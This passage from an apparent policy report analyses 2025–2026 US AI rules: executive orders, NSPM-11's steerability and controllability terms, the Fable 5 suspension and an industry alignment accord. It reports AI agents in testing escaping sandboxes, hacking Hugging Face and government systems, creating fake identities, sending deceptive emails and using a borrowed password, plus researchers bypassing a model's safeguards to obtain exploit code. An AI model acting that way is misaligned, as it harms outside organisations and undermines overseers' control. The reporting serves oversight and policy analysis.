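Hickok (2026) raised the opposite concern in Lawfare, that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Her criticism is hard to answer because agencies don't have to request the vendors' test results.

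### Measuring slant

The order's only evidence of bias is the three incidents it describes. They show that some models gave strange answers, but not how often models lean one way or whether the problem was growing. Neither the order nor M-26-04 cites a measurement of political slant.

OMB memo M-26-04 suggests two kinds of test. The first uses pairs of prompts to check whether a model treats opposing requests alike. The second compares a model's performance on ambiguous and straightforward questions, which might reveal a model that is reliable on settled facts but gives opinions when the answer is unclear. The memo adds that some comparisons should cover several languages.

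Both tests require someone to decide first which questions are open. A model should probably argue equally well for and against a higher minimum wage, but it should not give equal support to the claims that vaccines do and do not cause autism. An evaluator who included the vaccine pair would mark down an honest model as one-sided, and one who left out every awkward pair could make a slanted model look balanced. The score therefore means little unless outsiders can see the questions. But publishing the questions lets developers train their models to pass, which is a fair reason for GSA to have wanted some secrecy. An agency could avoid this problem by publishing the old questions each year and writing new ones.

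### Alignment rules under another name

Executive Order 14319 contains no form of the word "align", but M-26-04 contains two, both describing models. An agency may want extra information to assure itself that a model "will align with" the principles, and it should check "the alignment of such models" when they are open source. OMB may have meant only compliance, but the usage is close to how researchers use the word, because a model's behaviour has to comply with a standard that is partly a set of values.

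These texts can be read as alignment policy whether or not they use the term "alignment". Earlier federal documents left open whose intentions a model should match. The order decides this for one kind of behaviour. The government sets the default, users may ask for something different, and developers may not build in political judgments that users can't see. Vendors would comply mainly by adjusting training, fine-tuning and system prompts, which developers also use to align models in other respects.

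The opposing view is that the government has only set an accuracy standard for what it buys, as it might for thermometers. The law firm Crowell & Moring took a similarly modest view of M-26-04 in the title of its summary, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Calling the rule an accuracy standard describes truth-seeking reasonably well, since a wrong date is a defect in any product.

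It doesn't work for neutrality, because a question such as whether the country should build more nuclear plants has no accurate answer, and two chatbots could use only true statements while pushing users in opposite directions. Trump's example about misgendering contains no factual error, and his objection was to how the model ranked two values. GSA's final clause also suggests that the principles are separable, because it kept the wording about accuracy and removed most of the wording about ideology.

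The rules can be both purchase standards and alignment rules, because the first term describes their legal force and the second their subject. They cover only a small part of alignment, the opinions in a model's answers. Because the rule on encoding judgments includes the word "intentionally", a developer breaks it by deliberately giving its model hidden partisan views, but not if the model picks up the same views by accident. Alignment research usually gives priority to the accidental case.

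## June 2026: the frontier model order and "steerable, and controllable" AI

The 2025 purchasing rules concerned the opinions in a model's answers, but by the spring of 2026 officials were more worried about what a model could do to a computer network. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government test models with strong hacking ability before release. On 5 June, he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which lists the properties that security agencies should require of AI. One of them, steerability, comes close to what researchers mean by alignment.

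### Strong hackers and a cancelled signing

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos to only a selected group of users. Klare explains that it was so good at finding flaws in existing software that a hostile user might have used it to break into sensitive systems. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that Anthropic itself considered Mythos too dangerous for public release. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which added to the concern in Washington, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

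On 5 May, before the president acted, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because evaluators can learn little from a model's refusal to write an attack about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. According to MeriTalk, CAISI had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed the details from its website within a week of the announcement.

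Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May, with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft and summarised Politico's account of the cancellation. David Sacks had reportedly told Trump the night before that companies were already cooperating, and that a voluntary review might slow them down and later become compulsory. Another reason Politico reported was that the top chief executives could not attend. Some of Trump's supporters wanted more oversight, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to sign the order.

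The order Trump eventually signed, without a ceremony, is almost identical to the draft. Its ban on licensing, which Defense One presented as new, appears word for word in the draft. The main change cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Sacks secured the shorter period while others were pushing for a mandatory review, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Evaluators who need two weeks to set up their tests would have at most 16 days left to run them, compared with 76 under the draft.

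### How a model becomes "covered"

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
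3. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though Cameron and Defense One both described them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, government access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before public release. But "up to" sets only a maximum, so a developer who offered two days would still be within the order's terms.

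The threshold also identifies models that defenders should have. Section 2 directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share the flaws they find and distribute repairs. Giving defenders these models makes sense for hacking, because the ability to find a flaw is as useful for repairing it as for exploiting it, but the same approach would make little sense for nerve agents.

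Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because an agency with power over a model under another law keeps that power. The Commerce Department used such a power ten days later. The order doesn't address what officials may do if their tests show a model is dangerous.

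### The new trigger and the old one

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model within the rules | Broad use, large size and strong performance at dangerous tasks; for the time being, computing power above a published threshold | A high enough score on classified tests of cyber capability |
| Who applies the test | The developer, by its own calculation | The NSA director, if the developer asks |
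| When the developer can know | Before training starts | Once there is a model to test |
| What the developer has to do | Report on training, security and any red-team results | Nothing |
| What the government may receive | Documents | The model itself |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Suppose one company trains an enormous model that writes well but is no better at hacking than older models, while another trains a much smaller model that can break into a bank's computer systems. Biden's order would have required a report on the enormous model and probably missed the small one, while Trump's order covers only the small one. For anyone worried about cyberattacks, the new trigger is better because it measures the danger directly. Officials should also learn more from a few weeks with a working model than from a questionnaire.

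The order's weakness is that developers can decline to take part. Biden's order imposed a duty on companies with very large models, but under this one a company whose model can break into banks need never contact the NSA. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers don't take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

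### What a cyber threshold leaves out

Order 14110's examples of dangerous tasks involved weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control. Only cyberattacks remain in the trigger of Order 14409. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

For large general models this gap is probably small, since a model that leads in one technical field is usually strong in others. CAISI's 2025 instructions to test for biological and chemical weapons also still applied. The gap is wider for specialised biological models, which may have no hacking ability.

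The omission of deception and loss of control is more serious. A cyber benchmark is indirectly relevant to them, because a model needs some hacking skill to break out of a closed test environment. But it measures only ability, so it can't show how likely a model is to deceive people or escape their control.

*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic then disclosed three similar breaches by its own models. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations, and traced them to a few connected behaviours. The models had created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.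 Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, but nobody had told them to target outsiders. An evaluator could not have predicted that they would do so from a benchmark score, which would have shown only that they had the skill.

Section 4 of the order treats unauthorised access by AI agents as a crime that people commit. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including those who employ agents to take data for an unlawful purpose. The benefits office would face little risk of prosecution. Its agent used a borrowed password, but no employee had asked it to, and the office used the data to pay valid claims.

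The order does not use the words "safe", "safety" or "trustworthy", which fits the shift from safety to security that the Congressional Research Service saw in it. The order uses "trusted" only to describe partners.

### Four words for military AI

NSPM-11 uses more terms. It requires the "national security enterprise" (the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with a security role) to ensure that the AI it adopts is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines the noun form of each adjective. The last column applies these definitions to an invented model that plans routes for supply convoys.

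| Property | Definition in brief | The convoy planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Plans usable routes every day in the region it was built for |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | Still plans usable routes after a flood |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives | Engineers can make it put drivers' safety ahead of speed |
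| Controllability | People can monitor what the system does and correct it as needed | An officer can see a bad route and cancel it |

The definition of robustness follows NIST's broad sense and, unlike the one DARPA adopted the same month, does not require an attacker. The definition of controllability is close to the ordinary idea of control over an AI system. It doesn't mention shutdown, but "corrective action" presumably includes it.

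Steerability is the interesting addition because it concerns which objectives a system pursues, the subject of alignment, as well as how well it performs. A system is steerable if people can change its objectives, but it is aligned only if those objectives are the right ones. The convoy planner could be steerable and still misaligned if engineers were able to make it put safety first but never did, or if they didn't notice that it had learned to save fuel by sending trucks over a weak bridge. An agency that wanted to know whether a model's goals were right would need a further test, which NSPM-11 doesn't specify.

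The memorandum does order work that could produce one. Agencies must prioritize research on all four properties, and defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Until those methods exist, each agency has to decide for itself how reliable or steerable an AI system must be. The Pentagon also had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) observed that the memorandum dropped its predecessor's several layers of review before deployment.

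### Who does the steering

The definition of steerability does not specify who gives the "given set of objectives", but the rest of the memorandum leaves little doubt that it is the government. NSPM-11 refers repeatedly to the chain of command, and in an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, "steerable" means steerable to the commander's intent.

Much of this goes back to a quarrel with Anthropic. In contract negotiations in February 2026, the company insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", as Klare recounts. According to Gizmodo, the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for "any lawful purpose".

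NSPM-11 then directed agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that missions depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. The text doesn't mention vendors' usage policies, and its effect on those policies depends on how a vendor enforces them.

A remote switch that lets the vendor cut off access is clearly prohibited, and a filter that the vendor can tighten at will probably is too. A written promise by the Pentagon not to use a model for surveillance is different, because it gives the vendor no technical power to block anything. But agencies may refuse to sign one, and after February few vendors can have expected otherwise. The hardest case is a model that its developer has trained to refuse certain targets. The developer does nothing after delivery,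 but the refusals still prevent some uses, and an agency could argue that a model isn't steerable if the agency can't remove them.

Section 3(b) directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to drop companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to the White House. Klare describes section 3(b) as a mandate to terminate AI programmes with unauthorised corporate provisions, which slightly overstates it, since a single disputed clause would not be a repeated pattern.

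The government has a strong case for some of this. Soldiers can't rely on a tool that its supplier might switch off during a battle, and voters can remove a president but not a software company's directors. But being able to modify a deployed model also helps keep it safe. If a developer discovered that its model sometimes mistook ambulances for military trucks, the developer would need official approval before releasing a fix.

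A vendor's limits also offer some protection against a customer who is wrong about the law. NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the officials who want to carry out the surveillance will usually be the first to decide whether it is lawful. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis found that neither the lab, the executive, the courts nor Congress clearly had the authority to draw that line. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the language on constitutional rights "lip service". EPIC's suspicion is reasonable because the public text creates no outside review, though a vendor's promise alone would be a poor substitute for review by a court.

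The government can't do all the steering itself, because developers shape most of a model's behaviour during training, before a commander gives it an order. Agencies may customise commercial models or build their own under NSPM-11, but as long as they buy most of their models from a few companies, they will be choosing among objectives those companies have already instilled.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

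Anthropic released two new models on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Order 14409. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of security partners. Three days later, the government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off access for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

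A report from Amazon prompted the directive to suspend access to Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

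Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account needs some caution. But it reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the ban. Export controls were also an odd choice, because they can keep a technology from a foreign rival but can't stop an American criminal from using a trick to get past the safeguards.

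The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and Lutnick could reimpose the controls if it failed to do so. Anthropic therefore faced a penalty for not cooperating with the government, less than a month after the order had described cooperation as voluntary.

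Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the US Government" (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported this as alignment between the model and US interests, but the quoted words mean only that agencies agreed with one another. Neither Order 14409 nor NSPM-11 contains any form of "align", so in June 2026 the word still had its administrative sense, even in a dispute over the safety of a frontier model.

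OpenAI avoided a ban by limiting its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners until July at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, was more critical. He told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's readiness to cut off foreign use of America's best models so abruptly showed that its own export strategy no longer mattered to decision-makers. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". NSPM-11 had told agencies not to let any vendor hold a similar power over them.

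### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that two days later, a White House official confirmed it was complete but would not describe its contents. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, but the official said the White House didn't have to "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. On 4 August, staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

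Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two. Officials might read "national security risks" to include the biological and chemical weapons that the order's trigger leaves out, or to mean hacking alone. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access is an advance because, as Nolan points out, earlier proposals often neglected the risks of companies using unreleased models internally, and an unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face breach.

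The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is backwards on safety grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The exclusion may reflect the fact that many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers probably wouldn't submit them to the NSA. It isn't clear that the exclusion helps American developers of open models, some of whom told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) made a similar argument about the large companies that had seen the rules.

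Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency". Adam Thierer of R Street, who wants fewer rules, called the new approach de facto licensing and expected "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. By September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*), and a coalition from left and right was calling for publication.

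Order 14409 leaves every developer free not to take part, so Thierer's charge doesn't fit its text. The charge fits the treatment of Fable 5 much better, because a company that has watched the government take a rival's model off the market will probably volunteer even if it doesn't have to. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, as it was for GSA's bias tests, and here publishing them could also show attackers what officials fear most. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the rules for handling one, or the way officials choose trusted partners. The White House had still not released any of these when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

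## September to December 2026: "Super Intelligence" and an accord that names alignment

On 29 September 2026, about eight weeks after the White House finished the testing framework it would not publish, Trump signed an executive order that changed the government's name for AI. The same day, he signed an accord with six companies, which agreed to monitor the "alignment" of their models. None of the main presidential orders and memoranda on AI since 2023 had used the word in that sense.

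### What agencies must now call AI

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434, directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Agencies must also stop acknowledging the old terms "in any applicable setting", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*. Existing regulations, contracts, grants and archived records keep their wording.

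Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He also asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior". Kitson (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* that more than 50,000 replied and 65 per cent chose "super". The order gives a different reason, that today's systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence.

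The order sets no date for the switch, and agencies changed over slowly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), an online tracker, found that on 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used the new term. By 29 October the site was called SI.gov and no longer used "AI" at all. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found that in early December officials were mostly complying, but both terms were still in use. For example, the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

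The change also makes federal documents harder to search, because someone looking for federal statements on "AI safety" will now have to try "SI safety" as well. Searches about earlier policies may need both terms too, since the White House fact sheet on the order refers to the Biden administration's "SI policies", as Inside the Suits noted.

The order binds only the executive branch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy", and on 27 October he promised to ban it from "all relevant documents, and everything else". EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) noted that he left open whether the ban would reach beyond the federal government.

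### A new name for the old definition

The order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing definition in federal law, which Biden's Executive Order 14110 also used. The term therefore covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

Researchers use "superintelligence", normally written as one word, for something much rarer. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor whom Kitson quotes, gave the usual definition of it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

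| System | "Super Intelligence" under the order | "Superintelligence" to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Yes | No |
| The model that ranks benefit claims for checking | Yes | No |
| A model that beats most experts in some fields but not in others | Yes | No, though people disagree about how close it is |
| A system that far surpasses people in nearly every field | Yes | Yes |

This could cause misunderstandings. In the week of Giella's article, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would cover spam filters. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had recently warned that people might not be able to keep control of a superintelligence vastly more capable than they are. A federal official discussing that warning in a report would now need another term for the systems Wang meant. Representative Ted Lieu, a California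 Democrat, said Congress would keep "SI" for models that are close to the high bar or have reached it.

The order has little legal effect for now. The lawyer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, described the immediate change as linguistic, because statutes still refer to AI and mean what they meant before. More importantly, the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of super intelligence, along with possible changes to the laws that mention AI and any further executive action he thought appropriate.

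The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), expected the draft to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The speech covered model testing, cybersecurity, law enforcement and the danger of new international bodies that might hold back innovation. These policies don't settle which systems a definition should include.

Kratsios had two obvious options, both with drawbacks. He could keep the broad definition, and the law would still cover the same systems but under a misleading name. Or he could reserve the term for very advanced systems, as researchers do. But if Congress then replaced "AI" with the narrower "SI" throughout existing law, duties that now apply to simple models might lapse, and the model that ranks benefit claims would probably no longer be covered.

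The deadline was 28 November, but no draft seems to have become public by early December, and Giella's article of 6 December still gives the borrowed definition. Kratsios may have met the deadline without publishing the draft, since it goes to the president.

### Agents that reached outside systems

The accord with the companies followed what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The best known was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases by the end of September. In each, a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and entered someone else's system without permission. Meta disclosed a testing incident in August, and OpenAI's models also entered Australia's Medicare system. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's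 agents had accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

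The terms in earlier federal documents did not fit these events well. "Misuse" was wrong because the trouble did not begin with a user who wanted to steal from Hugging Face. "AI security" in its older sense was wrong because nobody had attacked the models. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is based on whether a model can hack, but defenders want models with that ability. Officials needed a way to distinguish a model that can break into a computer from one that does so when nobody wants it to.

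The word "alignment" makes that distinction, and the companies were already using it. The prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing leaked that same week, and it warned investors about harm from "errors, misalignment, or security exploits".

Some of the incidents may have happened because a model was wrong about the facts, not because it had the wrong goals. A model told to attack a practice target, and accidentally given internet access, might break into a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise. The benefits agent's login may also have been a factual mistake.

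### The text of the accord

The White House calls the document the Accord on Super Intelligence, but it is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk). No one signed for Microsoft or Amazon, which had both joined the commitments of July 2023, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended a technology summit in Washington that day.

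Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* printed most of the accord's text. The accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for safety and for earning the trust of customers and the public. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up "four layers of controls and audits".

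The key passage is in the layer on internal controls. Companies are to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models" through "robust internal controls", both in training and in use, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

Suppose one of the signatories had built the agent that borrowed a password to settle benefit claims. The table shows how the four layers might work if everyone did their job well.

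| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | The benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking or access | Engineers leave a password lying around in 1,000 simulated offices, and the agent uses it in 30 |
| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | The team confirms that the test would catch a borrowed password, and that the engineers have retrained the agent |
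| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | An outside firm hides passwords in places the engineers hadn't thought of, to see whether the company's monitoring notices |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems get fixed | The directors learn that the agent still takes the password in 2 offices out of 1,000, and ask whether it should go on sale |

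The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. According to Mascellino, the text says it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but commits the signatories to them regardless.

Press accounts of the signing don't name a drafter of the accord. Zuckerberg presented the layers of auditing and control to reporters, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This is weak evidence that he or his staff wrote them. The design closely resembles how banks and other large firms manage risk, with one team running the controls, another checking them, and auditors reporting to the board. Whoever wrote it probably knew corporate governance, but so did people at all six companies and in the White House.

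### What the companies promised about alignment

The accord doesn't define "alignment", and its wording allows two interpretations. On the narrow one, alignment "around" chemical threats means that a model reliably refuses to help someone make a nerve agent, as its developer trained it to. On the broad one, the company monitors whether the model pursues the goals that people intended, in any field where this matters. The phrase "areas like" leaves the list open, so the text permits the broad interpretation. But a company could defend the narrow one, because all three examples are dangers that officials had worried about for years as forms of misuse.

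The text also leaves open whose intentions count. In February the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over whether Claude could run autonomous weapons. A model that refused to do so would have been aligned with its developer's intentions but not its customer's. Each signatory can choose its own standard, so the six companies might monitor different things.

The accord still improves on Executive Order 14110 by naming capabilities and alignment separately, since the order covered deception only as a capability. A company that promised to monitor both has not monitored alignment if it measures only how well its model hacks.

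Companies promised to *monitor* alignment but to *ensure* that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The promise about hacking is therefore stronger. It is also much easier to check, because an investigator doesn't need a theory of the model's goals. "In unintended ways" presumably applies to hacking as well as to access. Otherwise the companies would have promised that their models would never hack, which would rule out the authorised security work that Order 14409 encourages.

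The clause covers the benefits agent more directly than most earlier federal texts did. None of the developer, the benefits office or the other department intended the login, so it breaks the promise under any interpretation. The clause is harder to apply when a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital, because it doesn't specify whether the user's intention or the developer's counts.

The accord uses several other words in their everyday senses. "Robust" describes the company's controls, not the model, and "controls" refers to procedures of the kind auditors check, not people's power to stop a system. None of the four layers requires a company to be able to shut a model down. Trump's national security memorandum in June had applied "robust" and "controllable" to the AI systems themselves.

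The audits are probably the biggest weakness. The internal team and the outside auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose the developer of the benefits agent had tested only whether the agent helps people make poisons. An auditor could truthfully report that the test worked as designed, and the directors would never hear about passwords. The text doesn't specify how much access the auditor should have, who pays, or whether anyone publishes the findings.

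### "Morally binding"

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that the models' complexity makes it very hard for outsiders to "get into" them. That is an odd defence of an accord that requires every company to let an outside evaluator assess its controls. The audits will be worth little if outsiders can't understand the models, and if some outsiders can, the government could presumably hire them itself.

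David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. His position had changed little since his Paris speech, but the companies he was working with had now promised to watch for misalignment.

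The signatories made more modest claims for the accord. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slower development, called it "a start", according to Basu, and said that AI has "very real risks" and that the means of dealing with them were "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also called it a start. Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, thought the framework was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. As Duball reported, he argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, since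 the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions.

Pascal's criticism is hard to rebut on enforcement, because the accord has no penalty or deadline and none of its four layers includes reporting to the government. The accord is weaker on reporting than the July 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to share information about risks with governments. It does better on auditing, which the 2023 text left open, because it calls for an independent auditor and a committee of directors.

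Penalties might still come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the courts. A company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC can act against deception. However, Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The courts may act before the FTC does. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs cite California's law on computer fraud and argue that it is no defence that the models acted on their own. If they win, developers will have a much stronger reason to monitor alignment than they get from signing a two-page document.

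Congress was unlikely to add penalties soon. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, although Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete, and called consensus "elusive".

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced on Truth Social that he was forming a Super Intelligence Force. He named four leaders: the Director of National Intelligence, the FTC chairman, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. He referred to the accord in the same post. Inside the Suits reported that, by the following evening, the White House website had neither an order setting up the force nor a copy of the accord.

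The FTC's place among the force's leaders could matter if companies break their promises. But the leaders don't include the Commerce Department, whose testing centre, CAISI, has more experience than most agencies of evaluating frontier models for dangerous abilities. Without CAISI, the force would have to find its own experts to judge how well a company monitors alignment.

A Justice Department task force issued guidance on compliance, which Giella attributed in December to a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The two task forces have very similar names but may be separate bodies. If they are, the one that Trump announced in October had produced little publicly after two months.

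Trump's public remarks that autumn were mostly about winning. In a television interview aired on 8 November, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not put the country "in a deep second position". By early December, his pledge to ban the term "AI" had not led to a second published order. On 4 December he again defended the new name as more accurate, then added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

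## What the choice of words shows about policy, 2023 to 2026

The September 2026 accord was the first of the main presidential texts on AI to mention model alignment by name. Word counts from the earlier texts help show how much the government's vocabulary changed and why "alignment" took so long to appear.

### How often each word occurs

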